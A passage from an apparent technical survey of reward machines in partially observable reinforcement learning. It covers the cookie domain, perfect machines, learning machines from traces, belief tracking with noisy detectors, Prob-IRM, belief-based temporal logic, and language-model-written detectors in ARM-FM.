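The running example is the cookie domain from earlier, where pressing the button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in the green or the blue room at random, out of the agent's sight. There is no cookie at the start. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cookie, which it eats, and it can then press the button again. If it presses the button while a cookie is still there, that cookie disappears and a new one appears in one of the two rooms at random.

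Four of the seven propositions give the agent's location (the hallway or one of the rooms). The other three indicate whether the agent is in the same room as a cookie, whether its last action pressed the button, and whether its last action ate a cookie.

The reward here doesn't depend on the past, since eating a cookie always earns 1. The agent needs memory only because it can't see into the other rooms. In the "never dropped" task, by contrast, even a robot that saw the full state would need memory. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) suggest that partial observation and task structure are the two main reasons agents need memory.

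### Three machines with the same reward

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three machines for this task. All of them give 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise.

- The one-state machine never leaves $u_0$.
- The three-state machine goes from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when the agent presses the button, and from $u_1$ to $u_2$ when the agent finds the blue room empty.
- The four-state machine also goes from $u_0$ to $u_1$ at the press. It then goes to $u_2$ once the history implies that the cookie is in the green room, or to $u_3$ once it implies the blue room.

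Here are the three machines on one run, leaving out repeated steps in the same place:

| Step | What happens | Propositions that hold | One-state | Three-state | Four-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts in the hallway | *hallway* | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | $u_0$ |
| 1 | It enters the orange room | *orange* | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | $u_0$ |
| 2 | It presses the button | *orange*, *pressed* | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | $u_1$ |
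| 3 | It returns to the hallway | *hallway* | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | $u_1$ |
| 4 | It finds the green room empty | *green* | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | $u_3$ |
| 5 | It returns to the hallway | *hallway* | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | $u_3$ |
| 6 | It sees a cookie in the blue room | *blue*, *cookie* | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | $u_3$ |
| 7 | It eats the cookie and earns 1 | *blue*, *eaten* | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | $u_0$ |

The hallway looks the same at steps 0, 3 and 5, but the agent should do something different each time. The state of the four-state machine tells it what:

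| Machine state | What the agent knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | There is no cookie | Press the button |
| $u_1$ | There is a cookie in the green or the blue room | Look in either |
| $u_2$ | The cookie is in the green room | Go there |
| $u_3$ | The cookie is in the blue room | Go there |

While the agent is in the hallway, no proposition indicates that the cookie is in the blue room. At step 5, the agent hasn't seen the cookie. The machine state encodes the cookie's location because a cookie appeared and the green room was empty.

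The one-state machine gives the agent no help. The three-state machine has no record of the empty green room, but it still allows an optimal policy, because the agent can always look in the blue room first and go to the green room only if the blue one is empty.

### Perfect reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a reward machine perfect if replacing the history with the machine state loses nothing that helps to predict the next observation and reward. Formally, for every history $h_t$ that any policy can produce and every next action $a_t$,

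$$P(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid x_t, o_t, a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state that the machine reaches from $u_0$ when it processes the labels for $h_t$.

Suppose the agent is at the door of the blue room at step 5. Given the full history, it will see a cookie inside with probability 1. The four-state machine is in $u_3$, which gives the same prediction. The three-state machine is in $u_1$, as it would be if the agent hadn't looked anywhere, so its state isn't enough to make that prediction and the machine isn't perfect.

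A perfect machine doesn't remove uncertainty. At step 3, the chance of finding the cookie in the blue room is one half, whether the agent uses the whole history or only $u_1$.

**When a perfect machine exists.** A belief is a probability distribution over the environment's states, given the history. After action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b_t$ into

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \omega(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

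The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the new observation. If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, a machine can therefore have one state for each belief and one proposition for each action-observation pair. Its transitions follow Bayes' rule, so its state always gives the current belief, which is enough to predict the next observation and reward. If the first observation can vary, the labels must also include it at the first step.

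This proves that a perfect machine exists for *some* labelling function, as is explicit in the 2019 version of the theorem, but a designer's own labels may not be enough. For example, without the proposition for being in the same room as a cookie, an empty green room and a green room with a cookie would produce the same label, and no machine could record the difference.

The number of beliefs is often infinite. Suppose the robot leaves a cup in a closed box, and each hour there is a 10% chance that a visitor takes the cup if it is still there. After $n$ hours, the cup is there with probability $0.9^n$, which is different for every $n$. A robot that can open the lid at any time needs all of these values to predict what it will see, so no finite machine can make these predictions perfectly. An approximation may be good enough, though. A machine that stops counting after 44 hours is never wrong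 by more than one percentage point.

Malegaonkar and colleagues show that a suitable finite machine may not exist even under a weaker requirement, which is that a machine over observations give every policy the same expected return as the environment does. They describe an environment with three states in which meeting this requirement takes infinitely many machine states. As with perfect machines, a finite number of beliefs guarantees that a finite machine exists.

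With a perfect reward machine, an agent that remembers only the machine state can do as well as one that remembers the whole history. The current observation, machine state and action determine the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Together with the next observation, they also determine the next machine state, because the label depends only on the action and the observations before and after it. The pairs $\langle o, u \rangle$ of observation and machine state therefore form an ordinary MDP, in which some policy that uses only the current state does as well as any policy that uses the whole history.

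A reward machine can allow an optimal policy without being perfect, as the three-state machine does. Toro Icarte and colleagues would have liked to search for such machines directly, but comparing two candidates would mean computing the best policy for each.

### Learning a machine from traces

The learning method starts with the propositions and detectors but no reward machine. The agent first acts at random for 200,000 steps and stores its observations, actions and rewards in records called traces. A program then searches for a machine that has at most ten states and fits the traces.

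Searching for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards would be a mistake, because in the cookie domain that is the one-state machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues look for a machine that predicts well instead. Predicting whole observations would be expensive, especially if they are images, so they predict only which sets of propositions can come next. Let $N_{u,\sigma}$ contain every set that follows the set $\sigma$ somewhere in the traces while the machine is in state $u$. The program minimises

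$$\sum_t \log |N_{x_t,\sigma_t}|,$$

summed over all traces. If someone guessed the next set at random from $N_{u,\sigma}$, they would be right with probability $1/|N_{u,\sigma}|$. The best machine is the one that makes a perfect series of guesses most likely.

Before the search, the program can delete consecutive repeats from the traces, which shortens a million steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000. In the shortened traces, the agent always goes from the hallway into a room. The number of sets that can come next is:

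| What has happened | One-state | Three-state | Four-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't pressed the button yet | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| It has pressed the button but looked nowhere | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It has then found the green room empty | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The five possibilities are the orange room, the green room with or without a cookie, and the blue room with or without a cookie. If the machine state implies that the cookie is in the blue room, only three remain: orange, green without a cookie, and blue with one. The four-state machine therefore gets the best score of the three machines.

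Deleting repeats is safe only if the length of a wait doesn't matter. In the visitor example, it would erase the number of hours, which is the robot's only evidence.

According to one of the paper's theorems, no machine within the size limit can score better than a perfect one, given unlimited traces from an agent that keeps trying every action. This claim is too strong for traces that still contain repeats. In the cookie domain, an extra machine state for "has just stepped out of the orange room" improves the score, because the next step can lead only along the hallway or back into the orange room. But the agent sees its own position, so the extra state does not help it. The proof does not account for the difference between the score, which uses labels, and a perfect machine, which may rely on the full observation.

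Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a machine can also get the best score without being perfect. In their example, an invisible force usually drags the agent down when it tries to move up towards a cookie, and a button turns the force off. A perfect machine needs one state for when the force is on and another for when it is off. But the agent can reach the cookie in either case, and pressing the button only makes this more likely, so adding the second state doesn't improve the score.

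The search starts from a random machine, tries every change to a single transition, keeps the best one, and starts again from another random machine when no change helps. On 120 test problems with a ten-minute limit, the search found the best or joint best machine in 85. A constraint solver did so in 60, but did better on small sets of traces.

The agent then learns a policy over observations and machine states. If it sees a set of propositions that its machine ruled out, it adds the new trace and searches for a machine again. It switches only to a machine with a better score, and then it must relearn its policy from scratch. The environment provides the true reward throughout. The definition of a perfect machine doesn't restrict the machine's own reward function, which the program fills in with the average rewards in the traces.

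### Comparison with recurrent networks

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method in the cookie domain and two other tasks with a similar layout, where each action has a 5% chance of failing. In the symbol domain, a symbol in the orange room, sometimes with an arrow, indicates which symbol the agent must reach in another room. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right symbol and -1 for reaching a wrong one. In the 2-keys domain, the agent must open two doors to reach coffee. Each door needs its own key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time. The keys may be in the same room or different rooms.

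They compared it with four deep learning agents. One received its last ten observations, which was enough in principle because any room is fewer than ten steps from any other. The other three (A3C, ACER and PPO) used a recurrent network called an LSTM. All four also received the labels.

The paper plots the best result from at least 30 runs for each of the four recurrent agents, but the median of 30 runs for the learned reward machines, which favours the recurrent agents. They did better than random behaviour, but even with this advantage they made little progress in any domain. With learned reward machines, agents reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and a nearly optimal one in the symbol domain.

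Q-learning for reward machines, which reuses each experience in other machine states, gave considerably better results in the 2-keys domain. Reuse can cause bias under partial observability, so to reduce it the method skips any machine state where the traces suggest the experience is impossible. In a separate test with a handwritten perfect machine of seven states, an agent that reused experience got the coffee in 83 steps after a million training steps. An agent that didn't took 102, partly because it kept going in and out of an empty room.

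These results show that a small explicit memory can make such tasks much easier to learn, but not that recurrent networks can't remember where a cookie is. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained several networks on a task where the agent sees an object near the start and must later choose the matching one of two objects. Agents with an LSTM were right 50% of the time, which is chance, but 98% of the time when they were given an extra reward for visiting new situations. The network could store the object well enough, but without the extra reward the agent hadn't learned to go and look at it. The recurrent agents in the cookie domain may have failed for a similar reason.

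### Later work

Much of the later research is on learning reward machines in fully observed environments. In these environments, the smallest machine that reproduces the reward is a sensible target, because the agent doesn't need the machine for information about hidden objects. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, learn such a machine by having the agent run chosen sequences of events and check the rewards. This requires an environment that can be reset.

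Shehab and colleagues learn a reward machine from an expert's behaviour, without rewards or a labelling function, in a grid where every cell is visible. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different paths, the machine must be in different states after those paths. A logic solver then finds labels and transitions that satisfy all such constraints. In a 4 by 4 grid where the expert patrols four areas in order, paths of up to nine steps were enough to recover the right machine and the right grouping of cells, apart from their names. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) had already solved the version with known labels. Neither method would recover the four-state cookie machine from a fully informed expert, because that expert would walk straight to the cookie and never need to remember an empty room.

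Malegaonkar and colleagues ask when a reward teaches an agent to remember. In one of their tasks, the agent must find an invisible path to a visible goal, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. Like the one-state cookie machine, a one-state machine reproduces the reward for this task, even though the agent has to remember the path. When the only reward was at the goal, networks with memory succeeded 14% to 20% of the time. Adding a small reward for each step of progress along the path raised the success rate of one of these networks, RetNet, from 16% to 75%. Equally frequent rewards for returning to familiar cells lowered the success rate of every network with memory to 7% or less. So a machine that gives the correct reward may still be a poor guide to what the agent should remember, and extra rewards help only if they depend on the right memory.

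Memory must also be updated when the environment changes. If the agent presses the button again, the four-state machine goes from $u_3$ back to $u_1$, because the old location is no longer valid. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this kind of updating and finds that networks with a learnable forgetting mechanism do better than those with more rigid memories. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), which trains agents to choose which past observations to keep, gives reward machines as a case where its approach can fail. For example, if the task is to visit two zones without ever touching lava, an agent may discard the one observation that showed it touching lava.

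### The machine stores evidence but doesn't create it

In all the cookie machines, every proposition is a function of the agent's actions and observations. The machine state $x_t$ is therefore a function of the history $h_t$, and for any proposition $\varphi$,

$$P(\varphi \mid h_t, x_t) = P(\varphi \mid h_t).$$

The machine state can add a great deal of information for an agent that has only the current observation, but none for an agent that remembers its whole history. Together, the observation and machine state can reveal a proposition that would otherwise have to be recovered from the history. They cannot reveal one that the full history leaves undetermined.

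When the cup robot returns and checks whether its box has moved, a reward machine can record the result, but adding states to the machine can't reduce the robot's uncertainty about the cup. To do that, the robot would have to open the lid or get a sensor that responds to the cup.

Nodari's master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes the labelling function as the source of the information and the machine as only its "storage medium". Nodari uses a simpler cookie world in which the cookie always appears in the same room. When the agent presses the button, the machine changes state, so the agent has information about the cookie before seeing it.

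The label in that example records only the button press, however. The agent infers that there is a cookie from the rule that a press always produces one, which the designer or the learning program built into the machine's transitions. If the button worked only nine times out of ten, the same label would leave the agent 90% sure that a cookie had appeared. The conclusions an agent can draw from a machine state therefore depend on how the world behaves as well as on the labels.

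Nodari adds that a labelling function could give the agent information that its observations never contain, as a form of advice. The state-based labels of Li and colleagues could do this, for example by indicating that a visitor had taken the cup. The reward machine would still only store the information.

The same dependence makes errors persistent, which is why Nodari's proposed attacks hide events from the machine. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a cookie in the green room when the room is empty. The four-state machine goes to $u_2$, and nothing the agent sees in the empty room will change that state. An agent that follows its policy for $u_2$ will keep looking for a cookie in the green room while the real one is in the blue room.

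## Acting on beliefs about hidden propositions

An agent can limit the damage from a false report, such as the one about the cookie, by allowing for uncertainty about the machine state. Suppose the cup task continues after a drop, and the robot lets go of the cup behind the box, out of the camera's view. If there is a 30% chance that the cup fell, the robot can act on a 30% belief that the machine has recorded a drop, instead of assuming that it has or hasn't.

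### The machine state as a hidden variable

Li and colleagues built a framework for acting on beliefs about hidden propositions in 2024. It adds an *abstraction model* $\mathcal{M}$ to the earlier POMDP, which has the hidden state $\langle s,u \rangle$. The true labels determine the reward during training, but the agent can't query them. The abstraction model maps the history to any output that is useful to the agent. It could be a detector, a classifier that outputs probabilities, or a network that predicts the machine state, and its output may be wrong.

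The abstraction model is separate from the POMDP. Its outputs are a function of the history, so any policy that uses them can be rewritten as one that uses only the history. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of model never changes the best possible behaviour, whereas access to the true labels can. The choice can still greatly affect how quickly an agent learns.

The useful quantity is the probability of each machine state given the history:

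$$\beta_t(u) = P(u_t = u \mid h_t) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid h_t)\,[\tau \text{ takes the machine to } u].$$

The sum runs over every sequence $\tau$ of states and actions that fits the history, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If the environment had few states and the agent knew all its probabilities, it could compute $\beta_t$ exactly with Bayes' rule. With camera images and an unknown environment, it has to approximate $\beta_t$. Li and colleagues compare three approximations, and in each the policy receives the history and the estimated belief.

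### Three approximations

The simplest is to trust the detector's best guess. The abstraction model outputs one set of propositions, and the agent moves the machine as if that set were correct:

$$\hat u_t = \delta_u(\hat u_{t-1}, \mathcal{M}(h_t)).$$

The estimate is always a single state, so it can't express doubt, and an error at one step carries over to later ones.

In *independent updating*, the model instead outputs a probability $\mathcal{M}(h_t)[\sigma]$ for each set of propositions $\sigma$. The agent combines these with its previous belief:

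$$\hat\beta_t(u) = \sum_{u',\,\sigma} \hat\beta_{t-1}(u')\;\mathcal{M}(h_t)[\sigma]\;[\delta_u(u',\sigma) = u].$$

Multiplying the two probabilities treats each reading as unrelated to all earlier ones.

The remaining approximation, a *history model*, takes the whole history and outputs a probability for each machine state without first estimating the propositions, so $\hat\beta_t = \mathcal{M}(h_t)$. It is typically a recurrent network trained on histories paired with the true machine states.

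### Digging twice in the same place

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mining robot on a 4 by 4 grid. The robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. It always knows its position, but it can't tell gold from iron pyrite. The four cells on the right contain gold, and the robot gives each a 0.8 probability of containing gold. Two cells nearer the depot contain only pyrite, but the robot gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3.

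An agent that trusts its best guess, with a cut-off at 50%, digs once at the 0.6 cell and is then certain that it has gold. Independent updating avoids this mistake but makes another. Suppose the robot digs repeatedly at the 0.3 cell:

| Digs at the same cell | Independent updating | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| $k$ | $1 - 0.7^k$ | 0.30 |

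Either every dig at this cell yields gold or none does, so the robot learns nothing by repeating a dig. "Correct" here means correct given what the robot knows, since the cell actually contains no gold. Treating the digs as independent also changes which plan looks best. With a 0.6 probability of gold at this cell, two digs appear to give an 84% chance of finding it, which is higher than the chance that one dig appears to give at a cell that does contain gold.

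The multiplication would be right for two different cells if the robot's errors about them were independent. One dig at each of two cells with probability 0.8 would then give a 96% chance of at least one success. But the formula also gives 96% for two digs at one such cell.

On a grid, the agent can fix this by updating its belief only the first time it digs in each cell. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested the fix with robot errors of different sizes in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, an earlier version of this work. The fix was much more robust than plain independent updating, which did poorly overall. Trusting the best guess worked while the errors were small, but failed once an error put any cell on the wrong side of the cut-off. The fix is hard to use outside a grid, because a robot with a camera rarely gets exactly the same image twice and so has no simple rule for telling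 which readings share an error.

A better detector doesn't necessarily help either. In the same paper's kitchen example, a cleaning robot waits outside a kitchen where each of three chores has a one-third chance of already being done. The best possible detector outputs one third for each chore at every step. Yet after ten steps, independent updating puts the chance that a given chore is done at 98% and the chance that all three are done at 95%, when the correct figures are still 33% and 4%.

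### Evidence about an earlier step

Li and colleagues call a method *consistent* if some abstraction model lets it produce the correct belief $\beta_t$ after every history. In a fully observable environment, all three methods are consistent, because the history determines the true labels and a perfect model could output them. In partially observable environments, only the history model is consistent in general.

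In a variant of the cup task, the robot lets go of the cup out of view. There is a 50% chance that the cup falls, and every fall leaves a visible crack. At the next step, the robot sees that the cup has no crack, so its belief that the cup fell should go from 0.5 to 0.

Trusting the best guess fails at the first step, because a single machine state can't represent a 50% chance. Independent updating represents this correctly by assigning half of its belief to the machine state for "dropped". But the machine has no transition out of that state, so at least half of the belief stays there whatever the model outputs next. The formula only moves belief forward along the machine's transitions, so it can't use new evidence to revise beliefs about what happened earlier.

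This fault differs from counting the same evidence twice, which wouldn't by itself make the method inconsistent because the definition allows any model, including one that outputs "no gold" for every repeated dig. Such a model would give the right belief in the mining task, though it would no longer detect gold.

The correct belief is a function of the history, so some model outputs it. This proves that the history model is consistent, but not that a network can learn the function. The difficulty is now in getting the training data, which must include the true machine state at every step. Only a simulator or a careful human annotator can provide that.

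The model also works for only one machine. If the designer adds a stage to the task, the machine's states change and the model needs retraining, whereas a detector for *holding* works in any task that uses the proposition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that rare events are also a problem. If the robot drops the cup in one run out of a thousand, 2,000 training runs will contain about two drops.

### Four test environments

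Li and colleagues compared the methods in four environments:

- **Gold Mining** is the task above, with a small cost for each move.
- **Traffic Light** is the simulated road from earlier, with a package to fetch before the agent drives home.
- **Kitchen** is the cleaning task. The agent earns 1 for leaving the house once all the chores are done, and pays 0.05 for opening the kitchen door and for each chore. Its machine has nine states, one for each subset of finished chores and one for the end.
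- **Colour Matching** has a simulated robot car that reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and then enters a portal. There are 18 possible colours, and the car must learn which name goes with which camera reading.

In Gold Mining the researchers wrote the abstraction models by hand, and the "history model" was independent updating with the first-dig rule. In each of the other three environments they trained neural networks on the 2,000 labelled episodes of random behaviour. These episodes totalled 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They also trained an agent with access to the true labels, as an upper bound, and a memory-only agent that did not use the reward machine's structure. The results are averages over 8 runs.

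| Environment | Best guess | Independent updating | History model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | takes pyrite for gold | digs repeatedly in one place | learns the task |
| Traffic Light | runs red lights in reverse | learns the task | learns the task |
| Kitchen | learns the task | never cleans the kitchen | learns the task |
| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

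Agents with a history model learned about as fast as those with the true labels and did about as well in the end. The memory-only agents made little progress anywhere.

An agent can succeed at the task even when its belief is wrong. The best-guess agent did well in Kitchen because each chore is more likely to be undone than done, so it assumed all three needed doing and went in to do them. The researchers therefore also measured the beliefs directly, using the probability each method gave to the true machine state in 100 test episodes of random behaviour. The history model was the most accurate in all four environments. In Colour Matching, the other two methods were noticeably less accurate on these episodes, although their agents had learned the task. The detectors were least certain when the car was near the edge of a pillar's range, and a trained agent could avoid this problem by driving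 closer.

The method used more labels than the figure of 2,000 episodes suggests. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the researchers kept training the networks with true labels while the policy learned, to show that partial observability is a problem even with virtually unlimited data. They didn't do this in Colour Matching, but that environment is nearly fully observable. The experiments are therefore good evidence for history models when labels are plentiful, but weaker evidence that a model can learn about hidden events from a small labelled set.

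Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, as a detector without further training. They gave it images of Traffic Light and asked for the colour of the agent's cell. Best-guess tracking and independent updating predicted the machine state nearly as well with its answers as with a custom network. They tested this on fixed episodes and did not train a policy on GPT-4o's labels. Today's models should read such images more reliably, but they still can't determine the colour of the light from an image that doesn't show it.

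### Prob-IRM: learning the machine from noisy labels

The agents in those experiments had a correct reward machine and, in training, correct labels. Prob-IRM, which Parac and colleagues published in October 2026, requires neither. Its agent learns the reward machine from the readings of unreliable sensors, one for each proposition. The agent must still see the full state and receive correct signals when a run ends and when it reaches the goal.

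Prob-IRM first converts each reading into a probability with Bayes' rule. In the toy office, 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Suppose the agent spends 10,800 steps spread evenly over the cells. It is at a coffee machine for 200 of them, and the sensor detects 198. It is elsewhere for 10,600, and the sensor gives 106 false alarms. So when the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there is any is

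$$\frac{198}{198 + 106} \approx 0.65.$$

With only one office, the same calculation for an equally good office sensor gives 0.48, so a detector that accepted only probabilities above 50% would never accept an office.

To learn a machine, Prob-IRM samples ten possible label sequences from each run, deciding each proposition at each step with a biased coin flip. It passes them to ILASP, a program that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. ILASP penalizes each example the rules get wrong and each extra rule, so a few sensor errors don't make the machine larger. Meanwhile, the policy trains with beliefs from independent updating. If these beliefs disagree too much with how the runs actually ended, ILASP searches again. When it finds a better machine, policy training starts over.

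*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presents the first version of the method, which stored the policy's values in a table and so had to round the beliefs. The 2026 version uses neural networks, which also work in continuous environments. Parać and colleagues tested it on three office tasks and on three tasks in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. In most of the tests, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy.

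The noisiest setting was 80% "confidence", meaning that a detection is correct 80% of the time. This is less noisy than it sounds, because the coffee sensor in the toy office needs an accuracy of about 99.5% to reach it.

Agents with Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with a handwritten machine in nearly every setting, but took longer to train. The exception was visiting four places in order at 80% confidence, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. A recurrent network failed at all three office tasks. An earlier method that takes labels at face value did well in most tasks without noise but much worse with noise. At 80% confidence, Prob-IRM handled sequences of up to three places, got worse at four and did very badly at five, because few runs of that length are free of sensor errors.

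When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the machine that Prob-IRM learned outperformed the handwritten one. The handwritten machine goes straight to success if coffee and office hold at the same step. Noisy sensors give this event a small probability at every step, and independent updating adds up these probabilities until the agent wrongly believes it has finished and the run stops. The learned machine accumulates this false belief more slowly.

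Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the same mistake as the miner. If the agent stands still at a coffee machine and the sensor reports coffee three times, its belief that it has coffee goes from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96. How wrong this is depends on the cause of the sensor's errors. One possibility is that the sensor makes the same error every time in the same cell, like the miner with pyrite. Another is that each reading has a fresh chance of error. Applying Bayes' rule to all the readings together gives:

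| Readings in one cell | Independent updating | Correct, if errors repeat | Correct, if errors are fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| coffee, coffee | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| coffee, nothing | 0.65 | can't happen | 0.02 |

So independent updating is too confident if errors repeat. If errors are fresh each time, it is too cautious about a second detection and ignores the absence of one, which should have cancelled the first.

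According to Parac and colleagues, the practical effect in their experiments was minimal. That is plausible for their main tests, where the sensors err at random and standing still at a real coffee machine only strengthens a true belief. Those tests probably contain nothing like the pyrite cell, where the same false alarm occurs on every visit. Another experiment comes closer because it replaces these sensors with trained classifiers, which repeat their errors when they receive the same input. In that experiment, even the agent with the handwritten machine fell short of the best performance, but the results don't show how much of the shortfall was due to repeated errors.

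The policy's reward in training also comes from the belief. At each step it is the rise in the belief in success minus the rise in the belief in failure:

$$r_t = \big[\hat\beta_{t+1}(u_A) - \hat\beta_t(u_A)\big] - \big[\hat\beta_{t+1}(u_R) - \hat\beta_t(u_R)\big].$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the overall change in the two beliefs during the run. They therefore train the agent to become confident that it has succeeded, which matches real success only to the extent that the beliefs are accurate.

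### Writing the task about beliefs

A designer can also make belief part of the task on purpose. Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Technical Report*, introduced distribution temporal logic, whose formulas contain two kinds of basic statement. A state predicate says that the true state is in some set, such as the states in which the cup is in the box. A belief predicate has the form $f(b) < 0$, where $b$ is the agent's belief over environment states and $f$ is any function that turns it into a number. With

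$$f(b) = P_b(\textit{in-box}) - 0.95,$$

the statement $f(b) < 0$ means that the agent is less than 95% sure that the cup is in the box, and its negation means that it is at least 95% sure.

Belief predicates can also refer to uncertainty in general. In the paper's example, an agent watches someone flip one of three coins, each with a different chance of heads. The task is to keep watching until the entropy of the agent's belief about which coin is being flipped, a measure of how spread out that belief is, falls below a threshold, and then to name the most likely coin.

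Belief predicates have the advantage that the agent can always check them. A closed lid hides the cup, but the agent's belief about the cup depends only on the agent's own history. If every proposition in a reward machine is about beliefs, the agent knows the machine state for certain. Li and colleagues instead use propositions about the world, and their agent is unsure which state the machine is in.

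When a formula also contains state predicates, the agent can determine only the probability that a run satisfies it. Jones and colleagues first test whether the run could satisfy the formula, treating a state predicate as possible if the belief gives it a nonzero probability. They then calculate the probability that the run did satisfy it, using later observations to revise the beliefs about earlier states, which independent updating can't do. Their version of the logic covers only conditions that a finite run can confirm. *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications* (2020) adds the operator "always".

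When the robot returns to its closed box, there is a 10% chance that a visitor took the cup. Its task is now to hand over the box once it is at least 95% sure that the cup is inside. If the box hasn't moved, the robot is 98% sure and can hand it over unopened. If the box has moved, the robot is only 36% sure and has to lift the lid. The box stays put in 87.5% of runs, so the robot rarely needs to look, and it hands over an empty box in 2% of all runs. With a threshold of 99%, it would have to look every time.

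The original task required the cup to be in the box. The new one doesn't, so a robot can complete it with an empty box. It can also fail when the cup is in the box, if the box moved by chance and the robot never lifts the lid. If the robot's beliefs are correct, the threshold limits how often it completes the task with an empty box. Among all the runs in which the robot stops because it is at least 95% sure, the cup is in the box at least 95% of the time, regardless of how the robot chose when to stop.

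That limit depends on the robot's model of the world. If visitors really take the cup 40% of the time, 12% of the unmoved boxes are empty, but the robot is still 98% sure that each one contains the cup. Over many runs, it could notice that boxes move 35% of the time instead of the 12.5% its model predicts. But in any single run, it completes the task as written.

The limit also fails if the robot's method of updating is wrong. With independent updating, the miner is more than 95% sure of having gold after nine digs at the 0.3 cell, though the correct belief is still 30%. This kind of error is simple to test for, because correct beliefs don't rise or fall on average when an agent gathers evidence about a fact it can't change. Correct beliefs that start at 30% can therefore reach 95% in at most $0.3/0.95$, or about 32%, of runs, so a method that reaches 95% every time must be wrong.

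High confidence about each part doesn't give high confidence about the whole. If a robot is 95% sure that each of twenty boxes is full, and the boxes are independent, it should be only 36% sure that all of them are. Similarly, a robot can be sure that an event will happen without ever being sure that it is happening now. Suppose a cup on a conveyor will spend exactly one of the next ten minutes inside a scanner, and the robot has no idea which. The robot is never more than 10% sure that the cup is in the scanner at that moment, so a reward machine that waits for it to be at least 95% sure will never change state.

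## How language models choose events and write detectors

Before an agent can track a proposition or hold a belief about it, someone has to choose the proposition and write a detector for it. In some recent systems, a language model does both. It can propose "the cup is in the closed box" as easily as "the gripper is open", and the wording doesn't show which one the agent's sensors can check.

ARM-FM is the best-documented case, because Creus Castanyer and colleagues published their prompts, several of the resulting machines and much of the detector code.

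### Two writers and two critics

ARM-FM starts from a task description in English and a picture of the environment. A language model called the generator writes the reward machine as plain text. Another copy of the model, the critic, compares the draft with a checklist and replies with either "no changes needed" or a list of fixes. They repeat this for a set number of rounds, and a person can check the result. A second generator and critic then write the detectors in the same way, with one Python function per event.

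The model also writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". After each action in training, the functions run on the simulator, and the machine changes state if they detect an event that triggers a transition from its current state. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction and learns from the sum of the machine's reward and the environment's reward.

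### What the prompts require

The published prompts are for DoorKey, a grid world where the agent picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a green square. The other tasks use the same prompts with a different mission and interface.

The first generator must reward progress along the way, use as few states and transitions as possible, and choose events that are true-or-false functions of the environment's state. It must not use raw actions as events, because the agent can try to pick something up when there is nothing in front of it, and only the state shows whether it now has the key. However, this rule can make events harder to detect, since an agent always knows its own actions, while the state can include things it has never seen.

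The first critic checks these requirements and looks for missing edge cases, setbacks without a penalty, and rewards that an agent could exploit.

ARM-FM's prompt for the detectors lists everything the code may use: the object in any given cell, the agent's position and direction, the object it carries, and the grid's width and height. Each function receives only the current environment, so "the key was never dropped" can't be a single event, and the machine has to store that history.

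The second critic has to confirm that each function returns true exactly when its event *becomes* true. No function of the present state can do this in general, because the present state doesn't show whether the event was already true one step ago. The published functions test whether a condition holds now. As with `lost_y_key` earlier, this is usually harmless, because the machine responds to each event only in certain states.

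None of the four prompts describes what the policy observes or tells the model to check whether the agent could detect an event. A model could have tried to check anyway, since the agent's position and direction roughly determine which cells are in front of it. But the prompts don't mention a field of view, so the model would have had to guess how far the agent can see.

### What the detectors read

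Creus Castanyer and colleagues printed 22 detector functions for four tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds:

| What the code reads | Number of functions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The object the agent carries | 12 | `has_key` |
| The object in the agent's own cell, sometimes with the object it carries | 5 | `at_goal` |
| Every cell in the grid | 4 | `is_door_in_env_open` |
| The agent's column number | 1 | `entered_goal_room` |

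The function `is_door_in_env_open` checks every row and column of the map and returns true if any door is open. For the KeyCorridor task, the model wrote `opened_red_door`, which checks only the agent's cell, so it is true only while the agent stands in the open red doorway. If the agent opens the door and turns away without going in, the function stays false. The two functions detect almost the same event, and no rule in the prompts favours either checking the whole map or checking a single cell.

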